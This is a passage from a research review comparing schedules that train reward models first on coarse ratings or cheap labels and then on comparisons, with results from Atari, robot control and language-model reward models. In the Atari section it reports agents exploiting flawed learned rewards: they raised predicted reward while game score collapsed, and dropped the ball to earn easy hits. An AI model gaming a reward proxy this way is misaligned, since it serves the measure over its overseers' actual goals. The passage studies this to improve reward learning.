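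A smaller bias would be easier to find with the smallest-gap rule. If graders added only 0.45 points for length, A and D would have scores of 2.0 and 1.95, and the rule would pair them first. People would prefer A 62 per cent of the time, while the model would predict 51 per cent. A large bias is harder to find because it moves the scores of long and short answers so far apart that the rule never pairs them.

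A developer can guard against this by reserving some comparisons, perhaps 25 of the 200 in the hypothetical schedule, for pairs that differ in length or another suspected trait, regardless of their scores. Random pairs can reveal biases that nobody suspected, but less efficiently. Neither method works if people reward length as much when comparing as when rating, and some evidence described earlier suggests that they reward it more when comparing. The developer then needs a separate standard, such as expert checks or tasks with known answers.

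## What have two-phase schedules gained in robotics and simulated control?

### Demonstrations, then comparisons, on Atari

In an early experiment, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*). The coarse phase used demonstrations rather than ratings, as in DemPref's robot studies. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each game, and the agent learned to imitate them. Training then continued with Christiano and colleagues' method, with an annotator comparing pairs of 1.7-second clips of the agent's own play.

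The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, with 500 made before reinforcement learning began and the rest made during it at a decreasing rate. In most runs, a program replaced the annotator and chose the clip with the higher game score. In a smaller set of runs, human contractors made the comparisons.

In the basic version, the demonstrations trained only the policy, but in another version they also trained the reward model. A program paired each clip in the first batch with a random clip of the expert and marked the expert's clip as better, which added 1,000 comparisons without human labeling. These labels are coarse because they rank all expert play above all early play and give no order within either group. They stayed in the training data to the end, so although the agent trained in two phases, its reward model learned from both sources together.

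The table shows average scores with 6,800 comparisons from the program.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
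| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent rarely scores by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent scores no points in most early clips, so the annotator has no basis for preferring one clip to another. The agent also improved a lot in Hero, where it reached 35,000 points, about half the expert's average. In Q*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations produced a better policy than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, which the expert played badly.

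Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. People made about 750 comparisons an hour, so the full schedule would take them nine hours. Recording the five episodes of Montezuma's Revenge took about 20 minutes.

Comparisons improved on pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, where they made performance much worse unless the automatic labels were also used. In Breakout, Enduro and Pong, the agents outscored the expert, which an agent trained only to imitate would be unlikely to do.

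When contractors replaced the program, the results were similar in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the contractors' labels were mistakes, which mattered mainly in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also rewarded things that the score ignores. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, and the agent became passive. A simulated judge has none of these biases, so results with simulated judges probably overstate how well a method works with human judges.

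### The moving target

When an agent is still learning, labels describe only the behaviour that existed when people gave them. Suppose people rate clips of a simulated robot that has just begun learning to walk. It falls over in nearly all of them, so the reward model learns that falling late is better than falling early. By the refinement phase the robot can walk, and people have to choose between a limp and a smooth stride, neither of which appeared in any rated clip. The model has to extrapolate to score these gaits, so its scores are a poor guide to which pairs are close in quality. The agent is also rewarded for any errors in those scores.

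Ibarz and colleagues showed how much damage such errors can do. They took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the model overrated.

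The frozen models had learned from comparisons made throughout an earlier agent's training, including its most skilled play. So labels that cover good behaviour aren't enough. During training, the new agent presumably tried things that the annotator had never seen the earlier agent do.

Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind in ordinary training. Once the agent used an exploit often, the annotator saw clips of it and could mark it down. A refinement phase offers the same protection if people keep comparing new clips from the current agent.

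### Labelling bad behaviour for free

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) studies a schedule with a separate first phase for the reward model. Its method, sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP), uses a single coarse label that no person has to provide.

A random policy first controls the robot for 50,000 steps. Random movements rarely achieve anything, so the method labels every step with the lowest possible reward, 0. The reward model trains on these labels with the squared-error loss. The same steps then go into the agent's replay buffer, the store of experience from which it learns, and the agent practises for a while with rewards from the pretrained model. A judge starts comparing or rating clips only after this practice has changed the agent's behaviour, so the clips show the new behaviour.

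The practice period partly addresses the moving-target problem. Without it, the judge's first answers would mostly be about random movements, which the model already scores low. In a door-opening task, Muslimani and Taylor confirmed that the agent visited different states after practising. Leaving out either the pretraining or the practice made the results worse.

A network could fit the labels perfectly by giving every step a 0, so it isn't obvious what the pretraining teaches. When Muslimani and Taylor instead set all the network's weights to zero, the policy was much worse. Pretraining on 50,000 random inputs instead of real steps also did worse. The network therefore seems to learn something from realistic steps, but it can't learn how to rank them, because every label is the same. Human ratings of the same clips would at least distinguish bad clips from very bad ones.

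Labelling every random step 0 is slightly wrong, since a few deserve more. This does little harm at first, and the algorithm later rescores the whole replay buffer, including these steps, each time the reward model changes. When Muslimani and Taylor kept the labels at 0 throughout training, the policy got worse. The method also failed when they took the initial steps from a fully trained agent, because labelling those steps 0 taught the reward model that skilled behaviour was worthless. The first phase needs data that are reliably bad, but they need not be random. Steps from a half-trained agent on a related task, such as standing instead of walking, worked about as well as random ones.

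Most of the experiments used a simulated judge that knew the true reward. Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four comparison-based methods on nine tasks, with five runs of each combination. SDP significantly improved the final return or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 cases, and the other 13 showed no significant difference. One of the four methods was PEBBLE, in which the agent explores widely before anyone judges it. With 100 comparisons, SDP raised PEBBLE's average return on a walking task from 174 to 490. With 7,500 comparisons, it raised the success rate on a hammering task from 10 to 66 per cent. On a running task, the rise from 583 to 705 could have been due to chance.

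All methods had the same number of labels on a given task, so the experiments show that SDP gives better policies for the same amount of feedback. They don't measure what percentage of labels SDP might save.

When agents learned from ratings instead of comparisons, the average return on the walking task was 931 with SDP and 363 without. Agents trained with SDP performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, in one case with only 60 ratings. But each simulated rating was the exact sum of the true rewards in a clip, so 60 coarse human ratings would probably not be enough.

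Muslimani and Taylor also tested SDP with 16 people, who compared two-second clips. Seven taught a pendulum to swing up and balance, with 40 comparisons per run, and twelve taught a cart to swing up and balance a pole, with 48. Three people did both tasks. Each person trained one agent with SDP and PEBBLE together and one with PEBBLE alone. On both tasks, adding SDP significantly improved either the final return or the speed of learning. On the cart task, SDP did about as well with people as with the simulated judge.

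That agreement is encouraging, but the participants had detailed instructions. For example, the researchers told them to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher and to treat spinning in circles as usually worse than barely moving. People with such instructions behave more like a simulated judge than the Atari contractors did.

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from comparisons, excluding work on language models, and found that fewer than half included tests with people other than the authors.

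### Cheap labels from a vision-language model

SDP's coarse labels can only mark behaviour as bad, but a vision-language embedding model can also recognise progress. Such a model turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses one to label clips of robot manipulation automatically. Its method, ROVED, scores each image in a clip by its similarity to a sentence such as "open the door". It then adds up the scores for each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as the better one.

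These scores are too noisy to serve as a reward by themselves, so ROVED sends some pairs to an oracle, a source of accurate labels that can be a person or a larger, slower model. It chooses these pairs by measuring the mismatch between the embedding model's label and the current reward model's prediction. When the label marks one clip as the clear winner, the mismatch equals the Bradley–Terry loss, −ln p, where p is the reward model's probability for that clip. Suppose the two thresholds are 0.5 and 2.

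| Probability p | Surprise | What ROVED does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 | Keeps the cheap label |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | May ask the oracle |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | Reverses the cheap label |

The oracle therefore labels the pairs on which the two models neither clearly agree nor clearly disagree, or a sample of them if there are more than the budget allows. Reversing a label without consulting the oracle is risky because the reward model could be confident but wrong about behaviour that was absent from its training data.

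ROVED repeats the same steps in every round instead of using separate phases. The agent practises, the embedding model labels new pairs, the oracle answers some of them, and the reward model trains on all the labels. The balance still shifts from coarse to fine, because the lower threshold includes an allowance that shrinks over time. The method therefore accepts the embedding model's labels more readily early on than later. Each round uses fresh clips, so the labels also reflect the agent's current behaviour.

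ROVED also uses the oracle's answers to improve the embedding model's labels. It adds two small trainable layers to the model and adjusts them to match the oracle. It also trains these layers to predict which action led from one image to the next, which requires no labels. Human ratings collected in a first phase, by contrast, stay the same even as the developer learns more.

On manipulation tasks from Meta-World, a standard collection of robot-arm simulations, ROVED matched or beat PEBBLE with 50 to 80 per cent fewer oracle labels. It also beat two of the other methods from the SDP experiments when all were given the same number of labels. An embedding model adjusted on one task needed little further help on a related one, which raised the total saving across tasks to 75 to 90 per cent. These figures count oracle labels, so they don't show how much of a person's time the method would save.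 The results also depend on a short sentence describing the goal, which is easy to match to an image when the goal is "open the door" but would be harder to match for a smooth stride.

### Ratings and comparisons trained together

Rating-based reinforcement learning and R4 were tested against methods that learn from comparisons, but neither combined ratings with comparisons. Two simulation studies combine them, but not in phases. These studies can show whether ratings and comparisons carry different information about the reward, but not whether ratings should come first or how much they help in choosing pairs, because the judge's comparisons didn't depend on the ratings. The moving-target problem doesn't arise either, since the agent's behaviour doesn't change between the two kinds of label.

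Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with cars. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for clusters of similar situations) and descriptive preferences (comparisons between two such clusters). Each reward model learned from 10,000 labels of one kind and then stayed fixed while an agent trained on it.

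The judged clips came from agents at 20 stages of training on the true reward, so they ranged from clumsy to expert. This range reduces the risk of exploitation, but a researcher needs an already skilled agent to get it. Metz and colleagues warn that even then the learned rewards are well defined only for behaviour like that in the clips, and they didn't expect agents to surpass the experts easily.

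No kind of feedback was best in every environment. Descriptions generally gave the best policies, demonstrations did best on a swimming task, and in each environment some other kind matched or beat comparisons. On the robot tasks, ratings and comparisons both led to reward models that correlated strongly with the true reward. When the researchers added errors to the labels, the correlation fell more for both than it did for descriptions. The errors affected the policies less consistently, and moderate errors sometimes improved them, perhaps by keeping the reward model from becoming overconfident about close pairs.

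Ratings and comparisons differed more when labels were scarce, because ratings got noticeably worse while comparisons still worked fairly well. This is a potential problem for a coarse phase, which is supposed to work with few ratings. But the experiment used equal numbers of ratings and comparisons, and each comparison covers two clips while each rating covers one. Metz and colleagues also set the rating scale from the full collection of clips before drawing the smaller samples, which they say may have affected the ratings in particular.

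To combine the six kinds of label, they put the predictions of the six reward models on a common scale and averaged them. On a running task, training on the average produced a policy as good as the one from the best single kind. On a walking task, it did no better than a typical single kind. In a preliminary trial on the running task, with labels for single steps, combinations of two kinds beat either kind alone as long as neither was corrections, the weakest kind. Averaging finished models is a crude way to combine labels, however, because a comparison can't correct what another model learned from ratings.

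Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, train one reward model on several kinds of label. They assume a single hidden reward function and write down how probable each label would be under it. Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, and ratings follow ordinal regression with cut-points. For demonstrations, better actions are more probable. The fourth kind of label is a stop signal, which a person gives when the agent has made too many mistakes. The chance of a stop at a given moment is

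1 − exp(−λ × accumulated mistakes)

where old mistakes count less than recent ones, and λ measures how impatient the person is. With λ = 1 and accumulated mistakes of 0.5, the chance is 39 per cent. Training adds up the logarithms of all these probabilities, so the developer doesn't have to choose weights for the different kinds of label. The assumed reliability of each kind takes the place of a weight.

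The experiments used three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks, with all labels simulated. In one set of experiments, each kind of label had its own quota, so combining kinds also meant more labels in total. In that set, ratings and comparisons together clearly beat either one alone on three of the six tasks.

In the equal-budget design, every combination of label kinds used the same total number of labels, which was 64 for most tasks and 256 for LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. An automated search chose how to divide the total between the kinds and how to train the model. The table shows the resulting policies' scores, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is one trained on the true reward.

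| Task | Comparisons only | Ratings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.0 | 61.6 | 64.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| Grid with traps | 74.5 | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| Acrobot | 98.3 | 99.8 | 97.5 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 56.6 | 41.2 |

Combining ratings and comparisons made little difference, although the results for the grids and LunarLander are uncertain by roughly 5 to 14 points and the two control tasks were too easy to show differences between the methods. The search could have given nearly the whole budget to the better kind of label, so a mixture should never do much worse than that kind alone. Where one did, noise or an imperfect search is the likely cause. Since mixing the labels helped so little, most of the advantage in the first design probably came from having more of them. The same holds for all four kinds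 together, which reached 91, 70 and 83 on the three grids with 385 labels but 62, 53 and 46 with 64.

Ratings did benefit from being combined with demonstrations, which differ from ratings more than comparisons do. With the same 64 labels, this combination reached 99 on the cliff grid and 88 on the sparse one, the best results on both. Demonstrations show where the reward is, which a clip of random movement rarely does. However, the budget counted a whole demonstration as one label, which understates the effort demonstrations require.

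Comparisons might have been more useful alongside ratings if the pairs had been chosen better. In the grid worlds, the clips came from a random policy and were paired at random, so many comparisons must have repeated what the ratings had already shown. MAVRL estimates the uncertainty in each reward, which a developer would need to pick pairs after a round of ratings, but Baur and colleagues leave choosing pairs this way for future work.

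They also tested the effect of bad labels that the model treats as reliable. On the three grids, they made the simulated comparisons almost random. With comparisons alone, the policies kept between 25 and 79 per cent of their former return, but with all four kinds of label they kept at least 90 per cent. Bad ratings reduced the combination's return even less, but bad demonstrations reduced it by half or more on two of the grids. Each kind of label had its own quota in this test, so the combination used more labels in total, which may again explain some of the protection.

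## What have two-phase schedules gained in reward models for language models?

*HelpSteer2-Preference* is the closest test of a two-phase schedule on a language model. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings and then on human comparisons of the same responses, and the second phase raised the model's RewardBench score from 93.0 to 93.7 per cent. Other projects have replaced the human ratings with cheaper labels, such as votes on web forums or another model's judgments.

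### Rating and comparing the same responses

For each prompt, annotators read two responses and gave each one the *HelpSteer2* grades described earlier. They then chose the better response, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a short explanation. They couldn't rate the two as equal, but they could mark both as too bad to compare. Three to five people judged each pair independently.

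These comparisons were noisy. Agreement on the direction and strength of preference was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues therefore converted each answer to a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and kept the three most similar answers for each pair. They dropped every pair whose three answers still differed by more than two points, about a tenth of the total. For example, if four people answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three most similar answers would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped. The researchers averaged the answers for the other pairs and also dropped the 22 per cent whose average rounded to zero.

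This left 7,118 pairs, with an agreement of 0.88. Some of the rise in agreement is automatic, because the filter removes the answers that disagree. It also removes many of the closest pairs, which would normally be selected for a refinement phase.

The comparisons mostly repeated information from the grades. Their correlation with the difference in helpfulness grades was 0.90, and 93 per cent of the strong preferences were between responses whose grades differed by three or four points. The correlation might have been lower if different people had made the comparisons, since these annotators had just graded both responses. Most of the new information was probably in the pairs with equal grades. In nearly half of these, people still consistently preferred one response.

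### What the comparisons added

The reward models all started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. The one trained only on helpfulness grades scored 93.0 per cent on RewardBench. The table shows the scores of models trained on comparisons, with and without training on the grades first, for the plain, margin and weighted losses described earlier.

| Loss for the comparisons | Comparisons only | Ratings, then comparisons |
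|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

A model trained on comparisons scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher when it was trained on ratings first. Adding comparisons to a model trained on ratings made much less difference. The plain loss slightly lowered that model's score, the margin loss left it unchanged, and only the weighted loss raised it.

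A refinement phase should help most with RewardBench's hardest chat questions, where accuracy was 84.2 per cent after the ratings. The second phase lowered it to 82.9 per cent with the plain loss but raised it to 85.7 per cent with the weighted loss, which gives close pairs the least influence. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators make more mistakes when a preference is slight. If so, a schedule that compares only close pairs would need several judgments of each pair.

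They raised the score further, to 94.1 per cent, by extrapolating the weights:

final weights = w₁ + 1.52 × (w₂ − w₁)

Here w₁ are the weights after the ratings and w₂ the weights after the comparisons. The formula moves the weights about 50% further in the direction that the comparisons moved them. The resulting model ranked first among more than 140 in October 2024. But the researchers tried 28 values of the factor before settling on 1.52, so part of the extra gain may be luck.

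### How secure is the gain?

RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs, so a gain of 0.7 points amounts to about 20 pairs if all count equally. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. They later learned that 42 of their training prompts shared a run of seven words with a RewardBench prompt. Without those prompts, the two-phase model scored 93.3 per cent. This drop is more than half the gain from the second phase, though they consider it minimal.

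Careful filtering mattered more than the second phase. When the researchers kept pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 per cent. When they also averaged all the answers instead of the three most similar, it fell to 92.3 per cent, below the score from ratings alone. A developer with noisy comparisons might therefore do better to stop after the coarse phase.

The researchers also trained on comparisons first and ratings second, which gave 92.2 per cent, worse than training on either kind of label alone. They attribute this to a mismatch of scale. Scores learned from comparisons range far beyond the grades, so the second phase began with very large errors. Rescaling the scores before that phase might have avoided the problem, so the experiment doesn't show that ratings should come first for any reason other than scale.

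It also doesn't show a gain at equal cost. The two-phase model learned from all the ratings and all the comparisons, while each baseline learned from only one of the two. Spending the same money on more ratings might have produced an equal gain. The comparisons in this project were probably cheap, because the annotators had already read both responses to grade them. A schedule that uses the ratings to choose which pairs to compare would lose that saving, since people would have to read the responses again.

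### Results for policies

Wang and colleagues used their best reward model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a policy. They tested it on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with those of an older GPT-4. Training with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the policy's win rate from 55.7 to 85.0 per cent. With the same reward model, PPO, a more complex algorithm, raised it only to 58.6 per cent.

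With PPO and an older reward model trained only on ratings, the win rate fell to 49.3 per cent. That reward model also had an older base model, so the drop may not be due only to the missing second phase. The researchers didn't train a policy with the ratings-only model from their own ablation, so it is unknown how much the comparisons helped the policy.

A cleaner test compared policies trained with DPO. The policy trained on real comparisons had a win rate of 52.8 per cent, against 47.7 per cent for the one trained on pairs derived from the grades. Collecting new judgments was clearly better than reusing the grades, although both policies did worse on this test than the model they started from.

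### Newer benchmarks and successors

RewardBench no longer separates the best models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that top scores exceed 95 per cent and that some questions contain giveaways, such as mathematics questions in which correct and incorrect solutions format their final answers differently. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 open reward models and found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 per cent often brought no improvement elsewhere.

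On seven benchmarks, including RewardBench and its successor, the *HelpSteer2-Preference* model averaged 71.6 per cent. A Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many, averaged 75.2 per cent, and one with 8 billion averaged 79.3 per cent. The 2024 scores are therefore useful for comparing the methods within that study but are weak evidence of what reward models can do now.

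Nvidia's successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, consists of 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many as before, and covers programming, science and 13 languages besides English. Annotators for the specialist subjects needed a relevant degree, work experience or fluency in the language. A reward model trained on this dataset scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model judges substance rather than style, and 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. The earlier model had scored 72.2 and 65.8 per cent in Skywork's tests. The new model also had a newer base model, so the comparisons don't account for the whole improvement, but Nvidia achieved it without a new round of ratings.

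### Web votes as the coarse phase

The first phase can use existing web data instead of paid raters. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced a step called preference model pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They collected 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 1.1 million pairs of comments from Reddit, and 1.4 million pairs of passages from Wikipedia. Each Wikipedia pair showed a passage before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism.

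The score of a Stack Exchange answer was

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number

plus one point if the person who asked had accepted the answer. Answers with 7 and 8 upvotes both score 3, so they can't form a pair, while an answer with 30 upvotes scores 5. This makes the score a coarse label.

Askell and colleagues then made the labels even coarser. They labelled the higher-ranked text in each pair good and the other bad, and trained the model to predict each text's label separately instead of ranking the pair, which resembles learning from a thumbs-up. They expected ranking to work better, but after fine-tuning on 500 pairs for a new task, accuracy was on average 5 points higher with the good-or-bad labels. After 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points.

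Their explanation is that a detailed ranking learned from web votes often conflicts with the one taught in the second phase, so the model first has to unlearn it. To test this, they made a random ranking of 676 symbols and pretrained models on scrambled versions of it. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more labels a model needed to learn the correct one. When the scrambling was heavy enough, a model without pretraining learned faster. Pretraining on good-or-bad labels worked about as well as pretraining on a moderately scrambled ranking. So when the first labels come from people with different standards, coarse labels may be better than fine ones even if both cost the same.

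The benefit of pretraining depended on model size. Askell and colleagues tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on seven tasks. With 500 pairs for fine-tuning, pretraining clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but didn't help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it helped the large models less. Only one task, choosing between summaries, resembles the comparisons people make between a chatbot's answers, so the results are only a rough guide to how many such comparisons pretraining would save.

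Pretraining also needed a second loss that taught the model to predict the text of the better response. Without this loss, the pretrained model learned faster from a small number of new labels but ended up worse than a model without pretraining. The researchers suspect that the pretrained model had learned to rely on trivial features such as length.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger project, found the same weakness. It trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. Early in training, a model chose the answer with more votes 82 per cent of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 57 per cent when it was the shorter one. Further training steadily raised the second figure without lowering the first. A short coarse phase may therefore teach a preference for length that a longer phase would partly correct.

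*WorldPM* then fine-tuned models on three smaller datasets, with and without first training them on the web votes. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter models without the web votes, then with them.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices between chatbot answers | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Correct and incorrect mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
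| Well-written answers with errors | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

Web votes helped most when the second dataset was small. Training on the votes and then on 7,000 pairs gave higher accuracy on all four tests than training on 100,000 pairs without the votes. The datasets also differ in quality, so this comparison doesn't show exactly how many labels the votes saved. The 7,000 pairs came from the carefully checked helpfulness grades in *HelpSteer2*, while GPT-4 had labelled the 100,000. The smallest dataset also reverses the usual roles of ratings and comparisons, because its second-phase pairs were made from ratings.

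The gains were smaller on people's choices between answers than on mathematics. Before fine-tuning, adding more web votes didn't reduce the loss on tests of subjective preference, whatever the model's size. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute part of this to style. As training continued, their models relied less on length and formatting, while the people and models that labelled some of the tests still favoured long, heavily formatted answers.

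The source of the votes also affected the results. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a smaller model scored 84.4 per cent on RewardBench after training on Stack Exchange, 77.0 per cent after Reddit and 69.0 per cent after Quora. Training on only the mathematics section of Stack Exchange still gave 83.3 per cent, so standards learned in a coarse phase can apparently carry over to other subjects.

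### Learning to tell models apart

In POLAR, a method from Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, the first phase needs no judgments of quality at all. The reward model sees a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response, and learns to recognise whether the same language model wrote both responses. If A₁ and A₂ come from one language model and B from another, the loss is

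−ln σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B))

In the second phase, people rank three responses to a prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the middle one above the worst. A policy trained with this reward model gets a higher reward for responses that resemble a good reference answer.

Dou and colleagues measured what the first phase contributed by leaving it out. Their 8-billion-parameter policy started at an average of 56.5 across 20 benchmarks. It reached 60.8 when trained with a reward model that had learned only from the human rankings, and 63.2 with one that had gone through both phases. The reward model that skipped the first phase was still competitive at predicting people's preferences, so checking only pairwise accuracy would have missed much of the benefit.

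The reference answers also helped. Without either references or pretraining, the policy reached 59.7. So POLAR's advantage over an ordinary reward model comes partly from having a good answer to imitate, which a developer doesn't always have. POLAR's first-phase labels only identify which model wrote a response, so the result supports pretraining in general more than it supports coarse ratings.

### Poor labels first, good labels second

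Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses, reports in *Command A* (2025) that reward models memorise their training pairs so heavily that their performance collapses on a second pass over the same data. The company therefore trained its reward model in two stages, with different data in each.

Cohere's first stage used about 4 million lower-quality pairs, relabelled by a group of existing reward models. The second used about 350,000 higher-quality pairs and a learning rate roughly 13 times lower. Some of the second-stage labels reflected the strength of human preferences, and others came from groups of models. When a model's label contradicted a person's, Cohere moved the pair to the first stage.

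Wang and colleagues saw a milder form of the same problem. They could train on the ratings twice, but a second pass over the comparisons led to overfitting. One likely reason is that squared error is lowest when the score matches the grade, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. Cohere used a weak form of the label smoothing described earlier, labeling a certain win 0.999 instead of 1, which still lets the gap grow to about 6.9.

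Cohere trained on pairs in both stages, so its schedule tests coarse data quality rather than coarse ratings. The company found the schedule practical, and the finished model scored 92.7 per cent on RewardBench. But Cohere gives no score for a model trained in one stage, so we can't tell how much the schedule gained.

### Can model-written labels replace human ratings?

If a language model can provide a rough ranking of responses, people can spend all their time correcting it. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries. GPT-4o first labelled the better response in each pair, and a reward model learned from those labels.

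To find GPT-4o's mistakes, the researchers then calculated how far the reward model scored GPT-4o's winner above its loser in each pair. A large positive gap suggested that the label was right. When the gap was strongly negative, they reversed the label without human review, much as ROVED does in robotics. People labelled the pairs with the next lowest gaps. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy GPT-4o labels, and repeated the process.

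For the conversations, accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent after people had labelled 6 per cent of the dataset. For the summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent after they had labelled 7 per cent. Xu and colleagues also used the final reward models to relabel the full datasets, then trained policies on the new labels. The table shows how often another language model chose each policy's responses over those of a policy without preference training.

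| Source of the labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted schedule beat human labels alone, perhaps because it also removed some of the noise in those labels. But it worked only because the researchers gave the human labels extra weight, by repeating each one several times in the training data, and left out GPT-4o's doubtful labels. In an experiment on the conversations, accuracy after five rounds was 87.7 per cent with both measures and 75.8 per cent with neither, hardly better than the 75.7 per cent the method reached with no human labels. A few good labels can add little if a developer simply mixes them with many poor ones.

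The saving of more than 90 per cent is in the number of labels. The human labels came from existing datasets, so the figure does not measure how much of people's time was saved. That saving could be smaller if the pairs that confuse a model also take people longer to judge.

Skywork used people differently. Liu and colleagues began with careful human labels and expanded them with language models. Over eight rounds, they looked for human-labelled pairs that their current reward model got wrong or was unsure about, and retrieved similar pairs from a large pool. If the model gave the correct response a probability p of winning, the number of new pairs was

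8 if p is 0.5 or less, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, otherwise

At p = 0.7, for example, the method retrieved three new pairs. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. This produced about a million pairs. In a second stage, the researchers applied the trained reward models to tens of millions of existing pairs without further help from people. They kept a label when the reward model was confident in it and used language models to check doubtful labels. They trained on 26 million pairs from a total of 40 million.

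This scheme reverses the usual order by collecting human judgments first and cheap labels second. The human labels serve a different purpose here, which is to show the language models what people want and reveal where the reward model is weak, so they must be collected before the large-scale labelling starts.

The 2026 music study by Ma and colleagues, described earlier, also found that a first phase on model-written labels improved accuracy on human comparisons. Model-written labels can therefore already replace much of the human rating needed to find a rough order, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did. But these labels also have their own biases. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it, and they still paid specialists to judge difficult subjects.

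Human ratings also put responses to different prompts on a common scale, which the comparisons in all these projects don't. Liu and colleagues considered having people and models score responses individually, which other work had found more effective, but decided they couldn't hold both to the same standard.
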